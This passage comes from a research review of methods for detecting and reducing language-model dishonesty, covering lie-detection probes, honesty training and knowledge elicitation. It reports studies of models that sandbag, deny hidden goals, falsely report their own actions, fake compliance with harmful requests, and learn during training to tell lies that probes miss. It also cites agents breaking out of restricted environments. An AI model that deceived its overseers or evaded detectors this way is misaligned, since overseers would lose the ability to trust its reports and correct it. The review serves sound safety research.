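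One study tested detection of contextual falsehoods on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each of the agent's steps, the study added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger when false positives were held at 1%, where the best probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than the main text monitor did.

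The researchers wrote the denials themselves, so the experiment shows that a probe can detect when a denial would be false, but not how well it would catch a misleading report that an agent wrote unprompted. The text monitor's high score also suggests that a good reader of the log can catch most of these cases without access to activations.

Honesty training also suits this kind of lie, which is the main target of OpenAI's confessions. But all three approaches require the agent to know that its report is false. The *AgentSWE* agents that made claims about code they had never run may have been guessing. Running the code would reveal whether it works, but eliciting the agents' knowledge would not, because they had not found out.

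### Sandbagging

Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly on maths questions in English but perform normally in any other language. A wrong answer to a maths question is an assertion, so a lie detector can score it. Other sandbagging, such as writing a deliberately dull essay, may contain no false statement for a lie detector to score.

Detectors have done poorly on ordinary sandbagging. The general-purpose probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 0.518, and the best of their specialised probes, based on instructions about concealment, reached only 0.657. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe could recognise the maths model's denials that it sandbags. The probe scored 0.63, their worst result on eight model organisms, but this rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model sandbagging. They suggest that the model may not have believed it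 was a sandbagger until it saw the evidence. Yet Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The model may have the relevant knowledge while doing maths but not when someone asks about its habits.

If so, a test that detects dishonesty as it happens should work better than asking the model about its habits. Elicitation can also target the ability itself. Asking this model a question in French will reveal its real performance, but a researcher has to think of trying French first.

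### Deliberately wrong answers to harmful requests

A model that receives a dangerous request can refuse, comply, or pretend to comply. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models this choice, with an example of each option. Many pretended to comply. The rate varied unpredictably between models. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and GPT-5 almost never pretended. A model's rate of pretending was unrelated to how often it lied on MASK, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

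The researchers then instructed models to produce fakes and tested these on eight automated judges of harmful content. The fakes fooled all eight, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. One model, for example, described how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist.

Linear probes did much better. On three models with about 32 billion parameters, they flagged more than 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. This comparison was easy because the fakes differed from the ordinary answers in subject and instructions as well as honesty. For a harder test, the researchers reworded school maths problems to sound harmful and told the models to deceive. The models sometimes answered correctly anyway and sometimes gave wrong answers to problems they could solve. The probes separated these two kinds of answer with an F1 score of 0.96 on one model and 0.73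 and 0.80 on two others. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, F1 was below 0.15.

When GPT-5 could read the large models' chain of thought, it did about as well as the probes. The probes gave no useful signal in a model whose chain of thought was unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect how the model reached its answer. This is worrying because a probe would be most valuable when the written reasoning doesn't help.

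Honesty training could presumably discourage these fake answers, but some developers may not want it to. A useless recipe wastes an attacker's time and hides whether the attack worked. Panfilov and colleagues advise against encouraging the behaviour, because a model that learns to deceive malicious users might deceive other users too.

### Denied hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, whenever its system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The model denied having this goal. It behaved like the original model for users on the free tier.

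On the enterprise tier, a probe detected the false denials with an AUROC of 0.997. On the free tier, where the model gave the same denial, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may not believe it has the goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag its denial as a lie. An auditor who tested only the free tier would still be misled about the model.

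Results on the eight model organisms were mostly good, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, including this one. Cooney and colleagues had earlier tested detectors on models of the same kind and got AUROCs of only 0.75 for two types of probe and 0.62 for the unrelated-questions method. The newer probes are larger and were trained on about 150,000 examples, which may explain the improvement. But a much simpler method did about as well. Measuring how strongly the model leans towards admitting or denying a lie when asked gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

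Both studies kept only lies in which the chain of thought showed that the model knew about its goal, so they provide little evidence about goals that a model never puts into words. Honesty training may struggle with such goals, given its weak results on the model that acquired its goal in training.

### Misleading truths and omissions

A lie detector that gives a low score to a true but misleading statement, such as "All tests pass", is working correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths from what their probes are meant to find. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

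A follow-up question can turn an omission into an assertion. If the developer asks "Does the program now handle every public holiday?", the agent has to admit the problem, lie or refuse to answer, and a detector can score the lie. Smith and colleagues suggest using a falsehood detector this way, questioning a model after an evaluation. But the developer has to think of the right question. She can ask "Did you leave out anything important?", but the agent may judge importance differently than she does.

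Very little research has directly tested whether detectors can find omissions. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on examples of fabrication, exaggeration and omission. The probes trained on omissions were best at detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, at both depths. But those denials are false statements, so the result shows only that omissions can be useful training data. The researchers also note that omissions are hard to label because the full truth is often unavailable.

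Honesty training in the strict sense, which teaches a model to say only what it believes, doesn't prevent the model from leaving out relevant facts. The developer also has to train it to volunteer them, which means deciding what is relevant. OpenAI's confessions do this for one kind of fact by asking the model to list every instruction its answer should have satisfied. Elicitation can recover an omitted fact that the model knows, but only if somebody asks about it.

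### Invented explanations

One of the starred questions that Hopkins and colleagues used was about how best to record the size, number and weight of fish. The star marked "a graph", but the correct answer was a chart. One model chose the graph and explained that graphs are good for comparing quantities.

When a star influences a model's choice of graph but the model gives another reason, it may be concealing the influence or inventing an explanation. If it has information about the influence when it writes the explanation, it is lying, and honesty training, lie detection and knowledge elicitation all apply. If it has no such information, there is no contradicting belief to detect and no knowledge to elicit, and honesty training can at most teach the model to say that it doesn't know why it chose the graph.

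The text is the same in both cases. Among Gemma 3 models, the share of explanations labelled as lies rose from 51% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 27 billion. Without knowing which case applies, it is hard to say whether larger models conceal more or follow the star more often.

Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint, supposedly from an answer key, pointing to another option. The model sometimes switched its answer. They then asked it, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" In Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, both a probe and the model's leaning towards yes or no identified the switched answers almost perfectly. So capable models seem to have information about the hint's influence on their answers.

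Models could have got that information without observing their own reasoning. The hint was still in the conversation, so a model could notice that its answer matched the hint and infer that the hint had influenced it, as any reader could. This method wouldn't work for an influence that leaves no trace in the text, such as a bias acquired in training. An overseer can check for some influences without relying on the model's account. For example, she can remove the star, ask the fish question again several times, and see whether the answer changes.

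### Falsehoods the model believes

If the model trained on documents that say to bake cakes at 450°F believes them, even a perfect lie detector won't flag its recipe as a lie, and successful elicitation will return the same wrong temperature. Honesty training doesn't change the belief either. Evidence from outside the model, such as a correct cookbook or a burnt cake, helps reveal the error.

It is hard to tell such a model from one that has only learned to say something false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It may believe this, it may be repeating a learned response, or it may be lying. They tested what gender-secret models believed with tasks that depend on the user's gender but don't ask about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the participle can differ for a man and a woman. An earlier model trained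 to believe that its user was female still assumed a man 23% of the time. Their two versions behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of cases. A model may therefore only partly hold a belief that researchers tried to train into it.

Politically censored models appear to retain the facts they suppress. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 sensitive questions and collected both true and false answers. On every model except the smallest, all their probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of at least 0.98. They used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so borderline answers would probably be harder to classify. Still, the result fits the finding that other methods can elicit the suppressed facts.

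### Claims nobody can check

When an AI agent claims that the scheduling system it rewrote works, and nobody on the staff can check, honesty training and lie detection can help only if what was learned from checkable claims generalizes to uncheckable ones. Knowledge elicitation is meant for this situation, but it has to avoid producing a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe instead of what the model knows.

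The faked answers to harmful requests come close to the case of a claim that no human can check. Ordinary readers and weaker models cannot tell whether a recipe for a chemical weapon would work, and the probes still identified the fakes. But a chemist could check the recipe, and the researchers had told the models to fake it. Nobody can check a claim beyond all human expertise, so the evidence that any of the three approaches works on such claims is indirect.

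### Coverage of the nine kinds

| Kind of dishonesty | Honesty training | Lie detection | Knowledge elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie under pressure | Applies, with some of its best results | Applies, with mixed results; in role-play it is disputed whether the model lies | Often enough to ask again without the pressure |
| Sycophancy | Applies; developers can measure progress without knowing beliefs | Only if the model still believes otherwise | Often enough to ask neutrally |
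| False report of its own actions | Applies, with promising early results | Applies, with strong results where the log contradicts the report | Only if the agent knows what happened |
| Sandbagging | Applies, with partial success | Weak on ordinary sandbagging; strong on faked harmful answers from larger models | Works if someone finds conditions where the model performs normally |
| Denied hidden goal | Good for goals in the prompt, weak for a goal acquired in training | Good on most recent test models, if the model believes it has the goal when asked | Works on some planted secrets |
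| Misleading truth or omission | Only if it also teaches the model to volunteer facts | No, unless a follow-up question produces a lie | Works if someone knows what to ask |
| Invented explanation | Can at most teach the model to admit that it does not know | No | No |
| Falsehood the model believes | No | No | No |
| Claim nobody can check | Depends on carry-over from checkable cases | Depends on carry-over from checkable cases | Its main purpose, with only indirect evidence |

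## How anyone can tell that a method works

To score any of these methods, researchers have to show that the test model believes the opposite of what it says. Suppose they train a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and a lie detector rates the denial as honest. The detector may have missed a lie, or training may have taught the model to act in a certain way without giving it any belief about having a goal, in which case the detector was right. Honesty training faces the same ambiguity, because a model that still denies the goal afterwards may be lying or may be reporting what it believes. If an elicitation tool finds no trace of the goal, there may also be nothing to find.

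### Why clear examples are scarce

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the lack of suitable tests is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They worry most about a capable system that strategically misleads its developers. To find out whether a detector works on such a system, researchers need examples of both strategic deception and honesty that they can label confidently. But whether deception is strategic depends on what the model believes and wants, which is often unclear from the text of a conversation.

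One obstacle is that a reflex can look like a strategy. A stick insect cannot stop deceiving predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened, so neither is deceiving strategically. A poker player is, because she bluffs based on what she expects her opponent to conclude and would play differently against someone else.

A model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications is harder to classify. The model summarises each application, and a second copy of it makes the decision from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that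 it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but think further experiments would be needed to tell. For instance, researchers could tell the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality.

A second obstacle is that a model may be role-playing rather than lying. In a widely used test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives an insider tip, which it can trade on in violation of company policy. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. If the model says no, it deceives the boss in the story, but it may be treating the exchange as fiction and assuming the user knows that. When Smith and colleagues asked models how plausible various system prompts were, most rated the prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark, much less plausible than prompts from real applications. They note that the question itself may have made the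 models suspicious.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. This was their explanation for why Gemini, when told that it was Qwen, was so hard to talk out of it. To test whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. Gemini then dropped the role as soon as they told it to stop. This does not fully rule out obedience, since an obedient model might also treat an order to pretend differently from a plain statement about what it is.

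All three obstacles come from the difficulty of working out what a model believes. We usually know roughly what an animal wants, so we can infer its beliefs from what it does. We know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model. A chatbot also only writes, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other action that shows which statement it believes.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody can currently tell whether detectors can catch strategic deception. How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. A developer who wants to find false repair reports can use a detector that catches them, whether the agent planned them or produced them out of habit.

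### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but none sufficient on its own. The most common is to look for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of why it made them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a sentence in a story counts as a falsehood.

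Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce the labelling problem by training their probes on contextual falsehoods, which are statements that the transcript contradicts. Based on Claude Fable 5's judgments, they estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. But to show that the probes also work on lies that nothing in the transcript reveals, they still had to establish what some test models believed.

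Another workaround is to label responses using the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that its response is deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model does not write down its intent, so it cannot show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words. This limitation will matter more if future models can plan without writing their reasoning down, or learn to disguise it.

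Researchers can also train a belief into a model, but they then have to check that the training worked, using the same methods they would use for any other belief. If they train the model to hide the belief as well, they can't use the easiest method, asking the model.

Studying agents at work provides more evidence, because agents act as well as talk, but their behaviour also has more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings. This seems less likely after the incidents of 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite agents that broke out of restricted environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Researchers still have to work out what the agents believed in each case.

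The remaining option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. They might, but a developer would want evidence before doing something as costly as pausing a model's deployment because of a detector's score.

A proposal for future work avoids the need for labels. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that model wins well over half of the games, the detector must be giving it useful information. But the detector might only have learned something about the game, such as that werewolves usually lie, so researchers would need to vary the rules. Current models may also struggle to lie without a private scratchpad to plan in, and a player that could read its opponent's scratchpad would have little need for a detector.

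### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the most thorough attempt so far to build tests in which the model's beliefs are verified. Cooney and colleagues first surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and judged that none came with enough evidence of what the models believed to support high-confidence claims. The creators of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended, and one group wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The creators of the secret-word and ciphered-instruction models had kept the secrets out of the training data, but the models could still have learned how to respond without believing that they had a secret. The survey also casts some doubt on the honesty-training results of Wang and colleagues, who included a password-locked model and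 a ciphered-instruction model in their tests.

Part of the problem may be that researchers built many of these models on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that confessed to behaviours it had never learned. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 27% of questions, depending on the subject. For example, it affirmed 3 of 11 false claims about sandbagging and related behaviour, while Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models affirmed none. It said it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". A version trained to have a hidden goal also denied having a secret objective, but said yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world. When such a model denies its real goal, it is hard to know whether it is lying or bad at describing itself.

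Cooney and colleagues then built two tests of their own. The first used trivia questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally. They asked each question once with a prompt encouraging honesty and once with a prompt encouraging a lie, drawing on 64 prompts of each type. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They ran this test on 31 models. They concede that some of the role-play prompts may have changed what the models believed.

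For the second test, the researchers trained 13 models to lie. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and had a model answer about 2,000 questions while following them. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the answers without the instructions, so that it would behave the same way unprompted. They did this for seven behaviours on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie consistently.

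The researchers checked the models' beliefs in two ways. They kept a lie only if the chain of thought showed that the model knew the truth, for example by noting that the user was female before denying any knowledge of the user's gender. But training had covered the reasoning as well as the answers, so a model might have learned to write that sentence automatically. They therefore also used indirect tasks, such as the French translation for the gender models and, for the maths models, a problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The models did not always act on the belief in these tasks, partly because they could often answer properly without it.

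The table shows the median results for the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both balanced accuracy and AUROC.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
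| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These results are only partial evidence that trained lies are harder to detect than prompted ones. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt, the Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions were already at or near chance, so they apparently could not detect this type of lie whether it was prompted or trained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the fine-tuned model is better evidence that fine-tuning makes detection harder.

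Some of the drop also comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set using ordinary requests. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 always has a threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 or more. The Apollo-style probe therefore ranked the statements better than its balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests, but an auditor without labelled lies from the model would not know where to set the threshold.

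The chain-of-thought judge did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the test favoured the judge, because the researchers had kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed and had told the models to reason openly about what they were hiding. On Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering, the same judge scored 0.53 even on prompted lies.

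### The circularity

Anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected its lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies already detected in some other way, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

For example, suppose researchers build 100 lying models, can prove the hidden belief in 40, and discard the other 60. If a detector catches 36 of the 40, they will report that it catches 90% of lies. If it would have caught only 15 of the other 60, it actually catches 51%. The bias would disappear if being able to prove a belief were unrelated to being able to detect the lie, but nobody knows how closely the two are related. The judge's result shows how strong the link can be when the proof and the detector use the same evidence.

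Researchers can test a detector more independently by judging what the model believes from evidence that the detector does not use, such as how the model was trained or how it behaves in unrelated tasks. But training may have taught the model to give an answer without believing it, and a belief that guides the model in an unrelated task, such as translation, may not be active when someone asks about it.

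When a detector misses a supposed lie, its developers can also explain away the failure by saying that the model did not really believe the opposite of what it said. Hollinsworth and colleagues said this of the maths sandbagger, citing evidence from activation oracles and the probe's better score after an example of sandbagging. They may be right, but the example also made the denial a lie that the transcript contradicts, and the probe was trained on lies of that type. If researchers can relabel every miss, no test could show that a detector fails. They need to decide what would count as evidence of belief before they run the detector.

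### Two standards of reliability

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several. It can be useful even if it tracks something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, rather than lying itself, because auditors will combine it with other evidence. Researchers can test the weak hope by checking whether the detector helps auditors find harmful behaviour, without proving what any model believes.

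Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with at least 95% probability", which a developer could use as part of the case that a model is safe. If an auditor initially put the probability of such a goal at 50%, and her detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest denials, it would have to catch about 95% of lies for an unflagged denial to justify that claim. A detector with the same false positive rate and a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would catch only 31% of lies, so an unflagged denial would lower her estimate only from 50% to 41%.

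The argument for aiming only at the weak hope is that auditors ultimately want to prevent harm, and a model may pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it. An honest model would then deny having the goal. One argument against is that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goal in many situations to pursue it without getting caught. Another is that evidence of such a goal would be more informative than a single harmful action, which could be a mistake that is unlikely to recur.

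Proof of belief would not be enough to reach the strong hope, because a capable model might recognise the test, deliberately lie clumsily during it and lie more skilfully later. Commercial training may also put more pressure on models to evade detection than researchers can reproduce. One response is to have a "red team" train models to beat a detector while a "blue team" tries to catch them, but Cooney and colleagues did not do this. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

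The weak hope is plausible but not yet established. Hollinsworth and colleagues' strong results in monitoring agents support it, as do their results on hidden goals, which were much better than those of June. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a study in which methods that read a model's activations failed to help an AI agent audit other models.

### What each approach can be scored on

Honesty training is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer can run a test of known facts, such as MASK, before and after training and compare the results. The comparison is still useful if some labels are wrong. In one MASK scenario, a church assistant admits that the staff know about rodents but invents reassuring details, and the benchmark does not count this as a lie because it checks only whether the staff know. Smith and colleagues found many such cases but note that differences between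 models would probably still show up. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues found honesty research more tractable than lie detection. Honesty training's advantage is smaller for hidden goals, because researchers again have to establish what the model believes.

Testing a lie detector requires a correct label for every statement, because wrong labels limit the score a detector can reach. An automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels on the Liars' Bench questions where Llama faces a harmful request. If the check were always right, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 77% on these questions. But the check also makes mistakes, and the researchers are unsure how much the errors matter. The problem is not confined to one dataset, since Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels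 on review.

Researchers cannot directly score elicitation on the questions it is meant for, because nobody has the answers. They can hide answers they already know and see whether a method recovers them, but success on those tests may not carry over to questions nobody can answer. Some answers can be checked once the model has given them. For example, if the agent that rewrote the scheduling system names an input that makes the system fail, anyone can run that input. The staff still cannot tell whether the agent is right if it says no such input exists.

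## Using a lie detector as a training signal

A developer can use a lie detector to flag a model's statements for review, and also to train the model. In experiments, some models trained this way have become more honest, while others have learned to tell lies that the detector misses. The outcome seems to depend on how the developer uses the detector in training and on what else the training rewards.

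### Labels, penalties and gradients

The least direct method uses the detector to alert human labellers. Suppose people compare pairs of reports from the coding agent in the holiday-bug example, and the developer trains the agent on their preferences. If the detector flags "I fixed the holiday bug", an expert checks the code and marks the report down. The training process receives only the preferences, not the detector's score, so the agent can learn about the detector's blind spots only through patterns in those preferences.

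A more direct method puts the score into the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtract a probe's sycophancy score *S* from the ordinary reward *R*:

new reward = *R* − λ*S*

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In reinforcement learning, every answer the model tries then brings feedback from the detector, but the feedback does not show how to lower the score. The model has to produce an evasive answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

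The third method differentiates through the detector. A linear probe's score is a simple formula in the activations, so calculus shows exactly how to change each activation to lower it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, add the probe's output *p*(*h*) to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = text loss + λ · *p*(*h*)

Each update pushes the activations in a direction that lowers the probe's score, whether or not the text improves. Training doesn't have to find low-scoring responses by chance, so this method puts the most optimization pressure on the probe.

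Which network the probe reads also matters. If it reads the model being trained, a change in the activations can lower the score without any change in the text. The developer can instead feed the model's text to a frozen copy of the original model and run the probe on the copy's activations. The model can then lower the score only by writing different text, though some of that text may still be dishonest in ways the probe misses.

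### Sixty-five thousand pairs of answers

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies the labelling method using 65,000 short conversations, each paired with a truthful answer and a lie. In one conversation, an entertainment app's log records that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the lie denies it. Every lie contradicts something in the conversation, so the labels are easy to trust.

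They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of the pairs, kept another 5% for testing, and put the remaining 58,500 through a simulated labelling process. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) explains that checking one long coding transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars, so a developer can afford few careful checks. The simulation therefore has costly labellers, who recognise lies and strongly prefer the truth, and cheap labellers, who prefer the lie because a model that is willing to lie can claim to have solved problems it hasn't. If the probe flags the lie in a pair, a costly labeller judges that pair. Otherwise a cheap one does.

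In the simulation, an undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The labeller chooses the lie with probability

*e*^(value of the lie) / (*e*^(value of the lie) + *e*^(value of the truth))

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which does not follow from its formula.)

The researchers then trained models on these choices in two ways. In off-policy training, the model learned directly from the fixed pairs. In on-policy training, a reward model first learned to predict the labellers' choices, and the model in training then wrote its own answers and learned from the reward model's scores. By moving the probe's threshold, the researchers could vary its true positive rate and see how often the resulting models lied. These are three of the models they examined closely:

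| Training | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies in the trained model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

In on-policy training, the share of answers that were lies jumped to over 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70–75%. In off-policy training, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. The original Llama model had lied in 22% of its answers, so training with a good detector made it more honest. With a mediocre detector, the cheap labellers' preference for lies outweighed the detector's effect. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so some of the remaining 8% may be the judge's mistakes.

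Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the two kinds of training to exploration. An on-policy model writes several answers to each question and gets a score for each, so it can find out which lies succeed. An off-policy model sees a single pair of answers that other models wrote.

### What a lie earns

A little arithmetic shows how surprising the high rates of lying are. Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which has a true positive rate of *t*. A share *t* of its lies earn −1 and the rest earn 2, so the average is

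2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

The truth always earns 1. Lying therefore pays, on average, only when *t* is below one third.

| True positive rate | Average reward for a careless lie | Reward for the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1 |
| 33⅓% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 57% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 1 |
| 95% | −0.85 | 1 |

At a 57% detection rate, a careless lie earns much less reward than the truth, yet the model trained at that rate lied in 93% of its answers. It had probably learned to tell lies that the detector misses. A detector that catches 57% of the lies in a dataset may catch almost none of the lies that a particular model has learned to tell. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the detectors used in training missed nearly all of the trained models' lies.

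The formula is only approximate because the model learned from the reward model's scores, not the rewards themselves. But the labels support the same conclusion. At a true positive rate of 70%, the labellers choose the lie in about 30% of pairs, so a reward model that could not distinguish one lie from another would have favoured the truth. The labellers choose the lie more than half the time only if the true positive rate is below about 38%.

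It is less obvious why any of the on-policy models became honest. Even with a 95% detector, an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, so the best strategy is still to tell only lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples to learn which lies would go undetected. A 95% detector misses about 2,900 of the 58,500 lies, compared with about 25,000 for a 57% detector.

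If this is right, a reward model that learns more from each example should make matters worse. The researchers tested this by giving the reward model the exact reward for each answer instead of the labellers' noisy choices. Lying then became dominant at a higher true positive rate than before. They doubt this is the whole explanation, though, because between true positive rates of 88% and 70%, this reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies improved only from about 35% to 55%, while the trained model's rate of lying rose from about 25% to 90%.

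This explanation is worrying for anyone who hopes to use the method on stronger models. It means honesty depended on training not finding a better strategy, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. But probes also get more accurate as models grow, and the results showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### The penalty for drifting

On-policy training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. Here, the reference was Llama after a short round of fine-tuning on the answers that labellers had chosen. The model in training maximises

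reward − β × drift

where drift, technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its answers have moved from those the reference model would be likely to give. A higher β makes drift more expensive.

When the detector's true positive rate was about 70% and β was below 0.05, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies. As β rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. With a true positive rate of about 90%, β mattered much less, and in off-policy training β made no significant difference.

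Taking the rewards at face value, an undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, and the penalty subtracts β points for each unit of drift. The lie is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 10 units of drift when β is 0.1, or less than 2 units when β is 0.5. Lies that get past the detector may be unusual enough to take more than 2 units.

The penalty protected honesty only because the reference model was mostly honest, and it would preserve a dishonest model's habits just as well. It also limits changes the developer wants. Cundy and Gleave note that developers now train reasoning models with ever lower values of β, so the largest models may not have this protection.

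### Why not check at random?

A developer could avoid these risks by having costly labellers check random answers instead. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches for a dataset of 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. Finding 300 lies to train a probe takes about 3,000 checks. If the probe has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, checking the answers it flags takes another 15,000.

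Making the same 18,000 checks at random would catch only 15% of the lies. A lie would then earn an average of 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, which is more than the model earns for telling the truth. With the detector, a careless lie earns −0.4. The detector therefore makes each check far more effective, provided the model does not learn to evade it.

Developers could save even more by marking down every flagged answer without checking it. In a dataset with 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, this would save 48,600 checks at a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Preliminary experiments with this version produced mostly honest models at true positive rates between 80% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. A threshold that catches nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers, and the researchers suspect the reward model learned more about the detector from these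 false alarms.

### Rewards for correcting false claims

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has reported better results from training with probes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B. Two probes find factual claims in the model's writing and flag those that are probably false. The model then writes a note keeping, retracting or correcting each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check the claims.

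The method's appeal is its low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini for the same job would have cost about $344,000.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but much of the reduction came from running the probes while the model was in use. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote made its later claims more accurate, which accounts for 35 percentage points. The corrections themselves account for another 13, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The 58% figure also depends on using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Hallucinations fell by roughly 31% in an untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

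The researchers found little sign of evasion. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Gemini judged whether the claims were true, so fooling the probes would not have improved the result. The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, attributes much of the result to running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. Because the probes never read the model being trained, that model could raise its reward only by writing text that scored better. Prasad and colleagues conclude that correcting mistakes was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, but they accept that longer training might change this.

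This is encouraging evidence for using probes as rewards, but weaker evidence for using lie detectors that way, because many hallucinations are honest mistakes. A model that is unsure of a fact may have no incentive to keep asserting it.

### Toxicity and sycophancy

Wehner and Fritz tried both an indirect and a direct method on toxic language. For the indirect method, Gemma 3 1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies to each comment, and off-policy training taught the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with the probe, and to 11% when a text classifier picked the replies instead. After training, the probe still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.977.

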